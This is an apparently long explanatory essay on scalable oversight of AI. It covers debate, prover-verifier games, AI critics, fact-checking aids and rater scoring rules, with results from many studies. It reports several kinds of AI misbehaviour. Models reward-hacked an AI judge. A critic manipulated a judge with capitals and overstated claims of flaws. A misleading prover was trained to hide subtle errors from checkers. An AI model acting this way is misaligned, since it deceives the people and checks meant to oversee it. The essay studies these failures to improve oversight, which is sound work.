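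Unstable arguments lose even when they are sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, and suggest that computers could check mathematical proofs while people judge questions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Barnes praised the mathematics but said that the method doesn't solve her original examples. The difficulty there was to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and rejecting both avoids being fooled without telling them apart. Nobody has measured how often true answers have stable arguments, so it is unclear how many true answers the method would reject. The explanation of Rule 407 is probably stable because it has only a few steps, but a long proof or a diagnosis by elimination might not be.

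At least one experiment has tested the method. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on reading questions from QuALITY, with larger language models standing in for the human judge. They report that debate consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning, because the systems exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative behaviour. They attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can learn, and say that the experiment's small scale doesn't fully explain it. But the trained models had only about a billion parameters, and before training the estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator to match the larger models' verdicts rather than to win the game. Their result suggests that the theorem doesn't supply a training recipe, but the experiment is a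 weak test of the theorem itself. No published experiment seems to have had people judge the final claims.

### Allowing for a share of wrong verdicts

Prover–estimator debate still ends with a person's verdict, and the prover decides which claim that person sees. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people always rated claims with a negative tone as improbable. A prover could steer the debate towards such claims. The estimator would then lose either by disagreeing with the person or by copying the person's mistakes and contradicting its earlier estimates.

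Irving had proposed a partial defence in May 2025, in UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, discussed earlier. The post assumes that people get a share ε of questions wrong. One side in a debate, the critic, chooses a rule that marks up to this share of all questions. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to a person, the critic may replace the answer with any other. The other side, the defender, wins only if its argument survives. If the assumption is right, one of the critic's possible rules marks exactly the questions people get wrong and corrects their answers. An argument that survives every permitted rule therefore can't depend on people's mistakes.

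Nobody could write out such a rule question by question, so Irving suggested saving a copy of the critic at the start and asking it about each question separately. As in cross-examination, the copy has no record of how the debate has gone, so it can't mark a question just because the critic is losing. Sampling questions would show whether it marks too many. But the copy would need to have worked out a great deal in advance, and Irving wasn't sure how to avoid this.

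The fraction ε of questions that people judge wrongly also depends on which questions are counted. People may be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet, but debaters trained to win have a reason to look for that 1%. If those questions come up 50 times as often in debates, relative to the others, people will be wrong on about a third of what they are asked to judge. Developers can find out which questions reach people by watching trained debaters, but they can't infer much about people's accuracy on those questions from their accuracy on everyday ones.

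The computer engineer Wei Dai raised the objection described earlier, that nobody can measure ε on questions with no known answers. In reply, Irving first suggested comparing ordinary judgements with those of expert teams, which requires knowing the distribution of questions. The comparison would reveal mistakes that come from haste or ignorance but miss any that the experts share, so it can show that ε is too low but not that it is high enough. His fallback was to set ε as high as the method can tolerate, which doesn't measure people's errors.

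Wei Dai also doubted that useful arguments would survive. Suppose ε is 1% and the distribution covers a million questions, so the critic may mark 10,000 of them. If the critic chooses its rule after hearing the topic, and the defender's argument depends on only 500 answers, the critic can overrule all 500. Measuring ε over the questions that come up in debates on that topic would make this harder, because the 500 would be a larger share of the total. But then people would have to be reliable on those particular questions.

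### When the judge is another model

Developers increasingly use AI models as judges because people can't read everything a system produces in training. AI judges also make it possible to train debaters for long enough to see what they learn. Researchers at Google DeepMind did this with competition mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task properly. One model solved a problem, a critic attacked the solution, and the judge's verdict on whether the solution was correct became the reward. The researchers compared this with training a solver on the judge's verdicts without a critic. They had the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

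Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post of the same title, report that without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while true accuracy rose briefly and then fell. This happened in every setup they tried. It is unusually direct evidence for the third premise, that training strengthens whatever earns approval, though here the approval came from a model. With a critic, accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed there. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers. If those two methods had peaked at 60% and 80%, for example, debate would have reached 69%.

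The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. It pointed out real mistakes, but it wrote in bold and capitals and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. Accuracy collapsed in preliminary experiments that did not limit the length of the critic's visible output. One of the paper's prompts allows a debater only 150 words outside its hidden reasoning. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that such a limit may also keep the critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

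Another question is which judges benefit from a critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compares debate with open consultancy, so the judges faced the stronger model's own mistakes. The critic was a second copy of the same model. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal give results for five pairs of models in a companion post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*

They measure accuracy with macro-F1, which weights recognising correct and incorrect answers equally and so penalises judges who approve everything. The blanket approver would score 43% and the selective rater 71%, although both agreed with the truth 75% of the time. The last two columns below show how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the claims themselves.

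| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

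Where debate helped, it mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. In one case, a program had to build a tree from n points so that the sizes of its branches added up to a given total, s. It should have rejected any total below 2n − 1, the smallest possible, but it used n as the cutoff. Without a critic, the judge ran through the supplied examples and approved the program. The critic pointed to the case of three points and a total of 3, which is impossible because the minimum is 5. The judge worked through that case and changed its verdict.

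In one failed case, the critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong result when n was zero. The judge drew up a table of checks, included a special rule for zero that wasn't in the program, and dismissed the objection. A lay rater could make a similar mistake if she heard that Rule 407 has an exception and assumed the explanation had already allowed for it.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that judges need to be above a capability threshold, but skill at the task alone can't explain which judges benefited. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 13% of its logic problems unaided and still benefited, while gpt-oss-20B could solve 59% of its coding problems and did not. The tasks differ, but the researchers' explanation fits better. They propose that the critic must be better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and that the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them.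 With only five pairs, that remains a hypothesis. The gain for the larger Qwen pair also shrank when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. They also did not train any model on the improved verdicts.

People may respond differently than AI judges to the same debates. Capital letters might put a human rater off, and she might get tired of tracing code. Carro and colleagues found that debate improved people's judgements but not those of weaker AI models. The AI judges in Wu's study gave in to mere disagreement, but Wu never tested people under that kind of pressure. So we shouldn't assume these effects would be the same size in human raters. The idea that judges have to check the critic's claims is easier to apply to people, because researchers could record whether raters open Rule 407 after an opponent mentions the exception.

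The DeepMind result applies more directly to the reward model that replaces the raters in RLHF. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that hard enough training against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws, and a reward model is a fixed source even if careful people supplied the ratings.

Neither experiment was designed to test obfuscated arguments. In the tree example, a single counterexample settled the question once the critic found it. Irving said in 2025 that the experiments since Barnes and Christiano's work had been too weak to detect the problem, and that UK AISI hoped to build question sets that would. Barnes wanted well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate, and wanted to test whether they reach the correct answer with very high reliability, a stricter standard than beating a baseline by a significant margin.

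## Making explanations easier to check

An explanation is checkable for a particular rater if she can find its errors in the time she has. Debate leaves the explanation unchanged and adds an opponent to argue against it. A developer can also train the system to write explanations whose errors are easier to find, or help the rater find them.

A readable explanation may not be checkable. The lay rater can easily read the answer about the handrail, but she could read it ten times without finding the error. If the system had instead copied out all of Rule 407 and noted the relevant facts of the case beside each clause, its answer would have been longer and duller. But if its conclusion had still been that the judge must exclude the evidence, the rater could have seen that this conflicts with the exception and with the landlord's claim about the shop next door. An experienced lawyer could check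 either version, so checkability depends on the reader as well as the text. Asking raters whether an explanation was clear measures only its readability.

### Training against a small checker

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a model only for correct final answers to grade-school maths problems. The model became more accurate, but its solutions became harder to follow. It began to solve each problem in several ways, and later its solutions were largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones. So training a model only for correct answers may produce work that raters can't check, even though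 raters have no influence on the reward.

The researchers' remedy was to train a large model, the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could judge. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its original training. The prover had two roles, which depended on its instructions. As the helpful prover it had to solve the problem correctly, and as the misleading prover it had to slip in a subtle flaw that changed the answer. Training went as follows:

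1. The prover writes many solutions to problems with known answers, and some are wrong through ordinary mistakes.
2. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, much as a reward model learns from raters' choices.
3. The prover trains against the verifier's scores. The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that score well, and the misleading prover for incorrect solutions that score well.
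4. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, including the ones that fooled it. They then restart both models from their original state and repeat the process.

A trick that fools the verifier in one round therefore tends to fail in the next, and the misleading prover took longer to find a new trick as the rounds went on. Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues think the verifier's size caused these problems, but they can't rule out badly chosen settings.

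They then tested whether solutions that a small model could check were also easier for people to check. Seventy-five contractors made about 16,000 judgements, with 45 seconds for each solution. Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so any rise in accuracy meant they had become better at telling the two apart. Contractors became faster and more accurate over the rounds. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those of the original model, which solved far fewer problems. The method therefore avoided making solutions harder to check, as rewarding only correct answers had done, but it didn't make them easier to check than they had been at the start.

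The incorrect solutions in that test were the helpful prover's own mistakes. In an earlier pilot, ten contractors judged the misleading prover's solutions, and their accuracy fell from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues warn that the contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month, so tiredness or practice may have affected the result. If these don't explain the fall, the training also taught the prover to deceive people better. The two provers are one model with different instructions, so a developer can't simply delete the misleading prover and keep the helpful one.

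In OpenAI's example of how the flaws changed, Aliya is three, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. A misleading solution from the first round multiplies five by nine and gets 36. One from the third round multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. Both solutions are easy to read, but someone who only redoes the arithmetic will miss the second error because every calculation in that solution is correct.

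### The cost in accuracy

The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as the model did when the researchers rewarded correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model rewarded only for correct answers.

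Kirchner and colleagues had suggested avoiding the loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and another explain the solution. Kim and Lee tried this with small models. They trained a solver only for correctness, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form the verifier could check, without changing the answer. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, while a single prover trained roughly as in the original method was right 22.3% of the time. That prover could not work through the problem before writing its solution, which Kim and Lee acknowledge may also have lowered its score. They did not test whether people could check the translations.

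The translator also has to write up the solver's wrong answers. Kim and Lee's reward takes points away when the write-up of a wrong answer is more convincing than average, but this works only if the developer knows the right answer. Otherwise, the translator would do much the same job as the model whose one-sided arguments raised the false-positive rate in Palod and colleagues' study.

Both methods need training problems with known answers. To help with legal advice or a diagnosis, models trained this way would also have to write checkable solutions when the answer isn't known. People would have to be able to check those solutions too, not just the small models used in training. A small model might have learned the exception in Rule 407 but make mistakes on long arguments, while the lay rater can follow the argument but doesn't know the exception. Training a prover to convince the small model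 would then not reward it for quoting the exception, which the rater needs.

On the other hand, the rater doesn't have to trust the verifier, because it runs before she sees the answer. The other designs give her an assistant while she is rating, so she has to decide how much to believe it.

### Criticism written by AI systems

Raters can get help from a critic, a model that describes what is wrong with an answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained critics mainly on summaries of short texts. People who saw the critics' comments found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. The comments also helped people find the intended flaw 50% more often in summaries that somebody had written to mislead readers.

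Saunders and colleagues argue that a rater who can't judge an answer may still be able to judge a specific criticism of it, because judging the criticism is easier, just as confirming a bug in a program is easier than finding one.

The handrail case partly supports the reply. If a critic points out the exception for disputes about control, the rater has two sentences to check, one in the rule and one in the question, as she would in a debate.

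Now suppose the landlord admits that he controls the staircase, so the original answer is right, but the critic makes the same point about control. The critic's quotation from the rule is still genuine, so to reject the criticism, the rater has to notice that the exception applies only if the parties dispute control, which they don't here. She can do this, though a hasty rater might stop after finding the word "control" in the rule.

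A third criticism might be that a handrail installed during a general renovation isn't a "measure" in the sense of the rule. The rule's text won't settle that, so the rater would need the legal knowledge that they lack. The reply therefore holds only for criticisms that point to something the rater can look up and understand. It also doesn't help when the critic makes no criticism. Saunders and colleagues found signs that even large models have relevant knowledge that they don't express in their critiques, so the lack of a criticism is weak evidence that an answer is right.

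### Errors found and false alarms

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and then rate critiques of that code. The contractors could tell good critiques from bad ones more easily because they knew where the bugs were. The researchers used these ratings to train their critic, CriticGPT, with RLHF.

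CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python programming experience and spent around 50 minutes on each review. When the code contained ChatGPT's own errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported many more trivial faults and bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who edited its drafts caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms.

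A critic that makes more claims finds more real errors but also raises more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure that adds a bonus for each passage the critique comments on, so a developer can choose the balance between the two. They don't know which balance would produce the best training data.

The answer probably depends on the rater. Suppose a critic makes a fixed number of criticisms, and longer critiques of wrong answers are more likely to include the real flaw. The rater accepts a true criticism 80% of the time and rejects the answer if she accepts any criticism. The table compares a rater who accepts 30% of false criticisms with one who accepts 10%.

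| Claims in the critique | Chance it includes the real flaw | Correct / incorrect answers approved, if she accepts 30% of false criticisms | Discrimination | Correct / incorrect answers approved, if she accepts 10% | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 70% / 50% | 20 points | 90% / 62% | 28 points |
| 2 | 60% | 49% / 28% | 21 points | 81% / 43% | 38 points |
| 4 | 80% | 24% / 10% | 14 points | 66% / 25% | 41 points |

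A long critique mostly makes the first rater approve fewer answers. Her false-positive rate falls from 50% to 10%, but she also rejects three-quarters of the correct answers and is worse than before at telling them from incorrect ones. The second rater benefits from the long critique because she can dismiss most of its false claims. A critic is therefore least useful to the raters who most need it, because they can't judge its criticisms.

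The experiments can't show where real raters fall in this table. Saunders and colleagues counted the flaws people found, and all the code in McAleese and colleagues' main tests contained a known bug. To measure discrimination, McAleese and colleagues would also have had to give contractors correct code and record how often a critique led them to reject it.

McAleese and colleagues came closer with answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem with one of these answers, contractors who saw its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Other contractors, who reviewed flawless-rated answers without critiques, gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Some of this difference must come from CriticGPT having picked out suspicious answers for the first group, and some may come from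 contractors believing a confidently worded critique.

These critics come from an earlier generation of models. In the 2026 experiments described above, critics helped AI judges instead of people, and one learned to write in capitals about catastrophic flaws. A critic trained to persuade human raters could develop the same habit, and raters would then have reason to distrust both the explanation and the critique. McAleese and colleagues similarly say that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones.

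### Which help improves fact-checking

Researchers at Google DeepMind have studied a wider range of ways to help raters. In her talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024) explained why average accuracy is a poor test of an assistant. Raters may do better overall with its help but worse than they would alone on the cases it gets wrong. She called this over-trust. Raters can also under-trust an assistant by ignoring it when it is right.

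*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which raters decided whether single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. An assistant, also a version of Gemini, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The researchers could show or hide each part of this output. They compared nine kinds of help with no help, using a separate group of about 72 people for each condition.

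The main comparison covers 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. It was right on only 60.5% of them. The table shows how often raters reached the same verdict as the assistant, whether or not they had seen its verdict. A few raters said they couldn't judge a sentence, and the table counts those answers as wrong. The 55% is an estimate based on the paper's other figures.

| What raters saw | Accuracy | Same verdict as the assistant when it was right | Same verdict when it was wrong | Difference |
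|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71% | 39% | 33 points |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79% | 36% | 43 points |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 55% | about 31 points |

Showing raters everything made them agree with the assistant more often, by about 15 points when it was right and 17 when it was wrong, so they got no better at telling the two apart. Quotations and search results alone made raters more accurate in both cases, although the improvement on sentences the assistant got wrong was too small to be statistically significant.

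Raters also relied too much on the assistant when they saw its verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning. Search results without selected quotations made no difference. A short debate, in which raters saw a case for each verdict, also made no difference. However, the assistant had not been trained to argue both sides, and raters had twice as much to read in the debate as in any other condition.

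A bonus for accuracy did not eliminate over-reliance. The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. Among raters without help, those offered the bonus did better on the sentences the assistant got wrong (67% compared with 61%). But even with the bonus, raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts did significantly worse on those sentences than raters without help.

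Quotations seem to help because the rater sees what the assistant found and draws her own conclusion. She still depends on the assistant's choice of passages, and guidance about where to look can fail, as the research questions did in Recchia and colleagues' experiment. But if the assistant quotes only the first sentence of Rule 407, a rater with a link to the rule can at least read the next one.

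The benefit did not last. In a later round with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, raters without help were right 74.1% of the time on the 280 sentences. Quotations no longer improved accuracy, and the full output with a confidence score reduced it to 70.0%. A developer who chose a form of assistance once and kept it might therefore make experienced raters less accurate.

### When the AI rates instead

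Jain and colleagues left only the 280 sentences to people. Across the full set of 1,918, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters without help and 80.6% for the majority verdict of several raters, so they let it rate most sentences itself. They sampled it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, and measured its confidence as the share of the remaining outputs that agreed with the majority of those outputs. People rated the sentences for which that share was 62% or less.

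On those sentences, the majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the assistant. The combination was right on 89.3% of the full set, and on 91.3% when raters also had the quotations. Practice may explain part of the 91.3%, because that experiment was open to previous participants. In the later round, the combination scored about the same with quotations (90.5%) as without (90.3%). The researchers also chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which would tend to raise the measured accuracy slightly.

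This design is useful for getting more correct labels out of a fixed amount of human work. But as a way to supervise a system that people can't check, it has a gap, because no rater would see the errors the assistant makes on sentences it rates alone. The paper's figures imply that the assistant was wrong on about 125 of these 1,638 sentences, which accounts for roughly three-quarters of the errors that remained in the best combination.

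This kind of confidence measures how consistent a system's answers are. A system with no information about the exception in Rule 407 might answer in all 50 samples that the judge must exclude the handrail. Its confidence would be 100%, and the question would never reach a person.

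## Letting raters say that they do not understand

When a question does go to a person, the rating form can let her decline to judge the answer. A lay rater who suspects that the handrail answer depends on law she doesn't know could then leave it unrated, and training would lose only a rating that carried little information.

Some forms let raters say that they do not understand but discourage them from doing so. Jain and colleagues let raters choose "Can't confidently assess" or skip a sentence, but asked them to try to avoid both. If a correct verdict earns credit and abstaining earns no more than a mistake, an unsure rater does best by always guessing.

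### Making it pay to abstain

A scoring rule can encourage abstaining by making mistakes costly. Suppose a rater gains one point for a correct verdict, loses three for a wrong one and gets nothing for abstaining. If p is the probability that her verdict is correct, giving it earns her on average:

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

This is above zero only if p is above 75%. With a penalty of k points, the threshold is k/(k + 1), so a penalty of 1.5 points would lower it to 60%.

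Two early debate experiments show how such a rule affects human judges. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for right or wrong answers to questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. Judges had 90 seconds with the story, an argument for each answer and short passages selected by the writers. In other conditions, they saw the story with the passages, or the story alone. They were most accurate when they saw the passages without the arguments, and least accurate with the story alone.

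The two arguments didn't respond to each other, which might explain why they didn't help. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Sixteen judges, selected for their accuracy in a trial round, had up to five minutes for each judgement. They answered on a seven-point scale and could abstain by choosing the midpoint. Arguments and rebuttals again made no significant difference.

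The researchers first set bonuses meant to make judges abstain unless they were at least 60% sure, then raised the threshold to 75%. The table shows the final judgements. The last column leaves out abstentions.

| What judges saw, and the threshold | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Correct among verdicts given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story and passages, 60% | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| Story and passages, 75% | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
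| The same with arguments and rebuttals, 60% | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| The same with arguments and rebuttals, 75% | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

When judges had arguments, the higher threshold removed about as many correct verdicts as incorrect ones. If the questions were equally hard, the withheld verdicts were no better than chance, and a developer would lose nothing by leaving them out. Without arguments, about two-thirds of the withheld verdicts would have been correct, so abstaining lost some information.

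At the 60% threshold, judges who read arguments were confidently wrong more often than judges who didn't, and confidently right less often. At 75%, they were confidently wrong slightly less often. None of these differences was statistically significant. The higher threshold was also used in a later round, with a reminder that abstaining was far better than answering incorrectly, so the bonuses may not fully explain the fall in errors.

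Several judges said they avoided abstaining because they didn't like to appear indecisive, or because they thought their job was to pick the answer that sounded more correct. Parrish and colleagues had to reassure them that they wouldn't lose the work if they abstained often.

However, a confidence threshold doesn't stop raters from deferring to the model. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who approves everything earns an average of 0.6 points per answer under the rule above. She has no reason to abstain, even if she understands none of the explanations.

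### Separating "correct" from "I could follow this"

A form could instead ask raters separately whether the answer is correct and whether they understood the explanation well enough to notice an error. The developer would then train only on verdicts from raters who said yes to the second question.

A tie button doesn't serve the same purpose as an "I don't understand" button, because a rater who understands neither answer and a rater who thinks both are equally good press the same button. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes tie votes as typically a sign of uncertainty or indifference.

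Suppose a rater compares 100 pairs, each with one correct answer. She can follow 40 of them and picks the correct answer in 90% of those. In the other 60, surface cues mislead her and she picks it only 40% of the time. Overall she is right on 60% of pairs, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a lead of 0.4 points for the correct answer. If the developer keeps only the pairs she could follow, the lead rises to 2.2 points. But if she wrongly believes she followed 30 of the other 60 and the developer keeps those too, she is right on 69% of the kept pairs and the lead is only 0.8 points.

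The benefit therefore depends on how well people recognise what they haven't understood. The illusion of explanatory depth gives reason to doubt that they do this well. Palod and colleagues' results add to the doubt, because answers were hardly more likely to be correct when participants said a summary had helped them understand. The lay rater would probably tick "yes" for the handrail, because the explanation gives no sign that anything is missing.

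Developers already collect separate labels for other qualities. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used four AI judges to label answers for correctness, completeness and faithfulness to the source documents. The judges' agreement was 0.77 for correctness but only 0.38 for faithfulness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A single overall verdict would have hidden that difference. But the judges weren't people, and none of the labels recorded whether a judge had understood the answer. No one seems to have published a test of whether a separate rating for understanding improves a reward model.

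### Testing whether the rater understood

A developer could test raters' understanding instead of asking about it, but existing tests mostly check something else. Parrish and colleagues required applicants to score at least 90% on a short reading test, and 249 of 400 did. About a tenth of the later tasks were catch trials, which paired the wrong answer with an argument or passages from another question. Workers who scored below 60% after at least five catch trials could not continue, but this rule removed only 6.2% of workers.

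Catch trials like these detect people who aren't reading, but not the careful lay rater who reads every word about Rule 407 and still misses the exception. A better test would measure how often each rater approves explanations that contain one subtle, known error. That would estimate the rater's false-positive rate directly, but only for the kinds of error the developer thought to plant.

Comprehension questions have a similar weakness. Someone who writes them from the explanation alone will ask when the handrail went up and what the rule forbids, and the lay rater will answer correctly. Asking her whether it matters that the landlord denies control would expose the gap in her knowledge, but the question writer would already have to know about the exception.

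Asking raters to explain the answer back requires no prepared questions. Rozenblit and Keil's experiments suggest that the attempt alone might lower a rater's opinion of her own understanding. But a rater can put an explanation in her own words without understanding it, and Wu's participants wrote plausible reasons for choices they hadn't made. The case for this method comes from research on people's knowledge of devices and policies, and nobody appears to have tested it as a filter for AI training data.

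### Committing to a view first

Prior commitment means a rater records her own answer before she sees the model's. It is one of several cognitive forcing techniques, which interrupt quick judgements to make people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

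Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, analysed results from 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system offered suggestions with explanations, and it identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw the suggestions and explanations immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to ask for help.

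| | No AI help | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI system was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI system when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions but did not improve their overall accuracy. Judging by the figures, it also made them slightly less likely to accept correct suggestions (about 67% compared with 72%). Acceptance of wrong suggestions fell more, so the gap between the two acceptance rates rose from about 8 points to 19. A wider gap would matter little to someone choosing lunch, but it would make ratings considerably more useful for training.

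The three techniques didn't differ significantly from one another, so the improvement can't be credited to prior commitment in particular. Participants found the forced versions more complex. When the AI system was wrong, people who enjoy demanding thought and people who don't both became much better at finding the right ingredient with the techniques. But the techniques helped only the first group on the full task, which also included choosing the best replacement.

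Committing to an answer can also make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays of dogs with help from a real diagnostic system. Those who had to record a diagnosis before seeing the system's later changed only 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with it, although the system was more accurate than they were. On findings where experts usually agree, this group was right more often than the radiologists who saw the system's diagnoses from the start when the system was wrong (66% compared with 62%), but less often when it was right (94% compared with 96%). With so few radiologists, these differences could be due to chance.

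Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing techniques failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations in an experiment where 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Recchia and colleagues' participants all gave an estimate before reading the model's answer, and they still became more confident in its mistakes. But they knew little about most of the questions when they gave their estimates. A rater whose first answer is a guess has nothing to check the explanation against. It might work better to let her look up Rule 407 before she gives her first answer.

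### Weighting ratings by confidence

A developer can also keep every rating but give more weight to the ones raters are sure of. In reward-model training, this means multiplying the penalty for each pair by a weight, so choices raters are unsure of change the scores less. UK AISI lists this as an open question in its research agenda, along with whether pooling, discussion and more time to reflect would help.

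Some evidence suggests that strong preferences are more stable than slight ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared 75 pairs of AI responses again after three days. They preferred the same response 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the gap could be due to chance. Even a stable preference can be wrong, because a rater may make the same mistake twice.

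*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a small AI model as the rater. A larger model scored 71.3% on the paper's main measure when trained on only the 30% of comparisons that one such rater was most confident about, compared with 63.2% when trained on all of them. However, an AI model's confidence is a calculated probability, which may track its accuracy better than a person's feeling of certainty does.

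With people, the same cue can produce both the error and the confidence. Suppose 60% of lay raters feel sure about the handrail and 80% of those prefer the confident wrong answer, while the rest choose at random. If all raters are counted equally, the wrong answer wins 68% of comparisons and leads by about 0.8 points. If only the raters who feel sure are counted, it wins 80% and leads by 1.4.

Debate experiments give conflicting evidence about how far to trust raters' confidence. Carro and colleagues found that judges who were highly confident after a debate were more reliable, but Liu and colleagues found that their most confident participants were usually wrong. A developer would therefore need to check how well raters' confidence predicts their accuracy on questions with known answers before using it to weight their ratings. Those questions would have to be misleading in the same ways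 as the real ones.

### Pooling and discussion

Pooling several people's ratings removes errors that they make independently. Taking the majority vote of an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence raised the accuracy of Jain and colleagues' unaided raters from 75.1% to 80.6%. If five raters each independently had a 75.1% chance of being right on every sentence, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. The actual gain was smaller, which suggests that many raters struggled with the same sentences.

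When most people share an error, pooling their ratings makes the result worse. If each lay rater has a 40% chance of choosing the right answer, a majority of five will choose it 32% of the time, and a majority of 25 only 15% of the time. Requiring unanimity would remove many of these errors but could also discard most items. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five raters agreed completely on only about a quarter of items. Disagreement also does not always mean that raters failed to understand. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) attributes much of it to people wanting different things from an answer.

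Discussion might work better, because only one person has to know about the exception and tell the others. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, asked 5,180 people at a live event to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Participants then discussed some of the questions in groups of five. The average of four groups' agreed answers had about half the error of the average of 1,400 individual first answers. This benefit may not extend to lay raters judging specialist explanations, because most people have some idea how tall a tower is, but a group of five lay raters may include nobody who has heard of Rule 407.

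Evidence from AI debates is weaker. When Carro and colleagues combined human judges' verdicts in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Single judges reached 57.6% after the debate, but the groups were so small that chance could explain the difference. Discussion also carried a risk. In panels of similar judges, outnumbered judges gave up their answers more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The opposite happened in more diverse panels.

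None of the group methods in that study significantly improved accuracy when the judges were AI models. In contrast, *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports that AI reviewers' ratings of research papers came closer to human experts' verdicts after discussion. The tasks differ too much for either result to show what human raters would gain.

### Using experts

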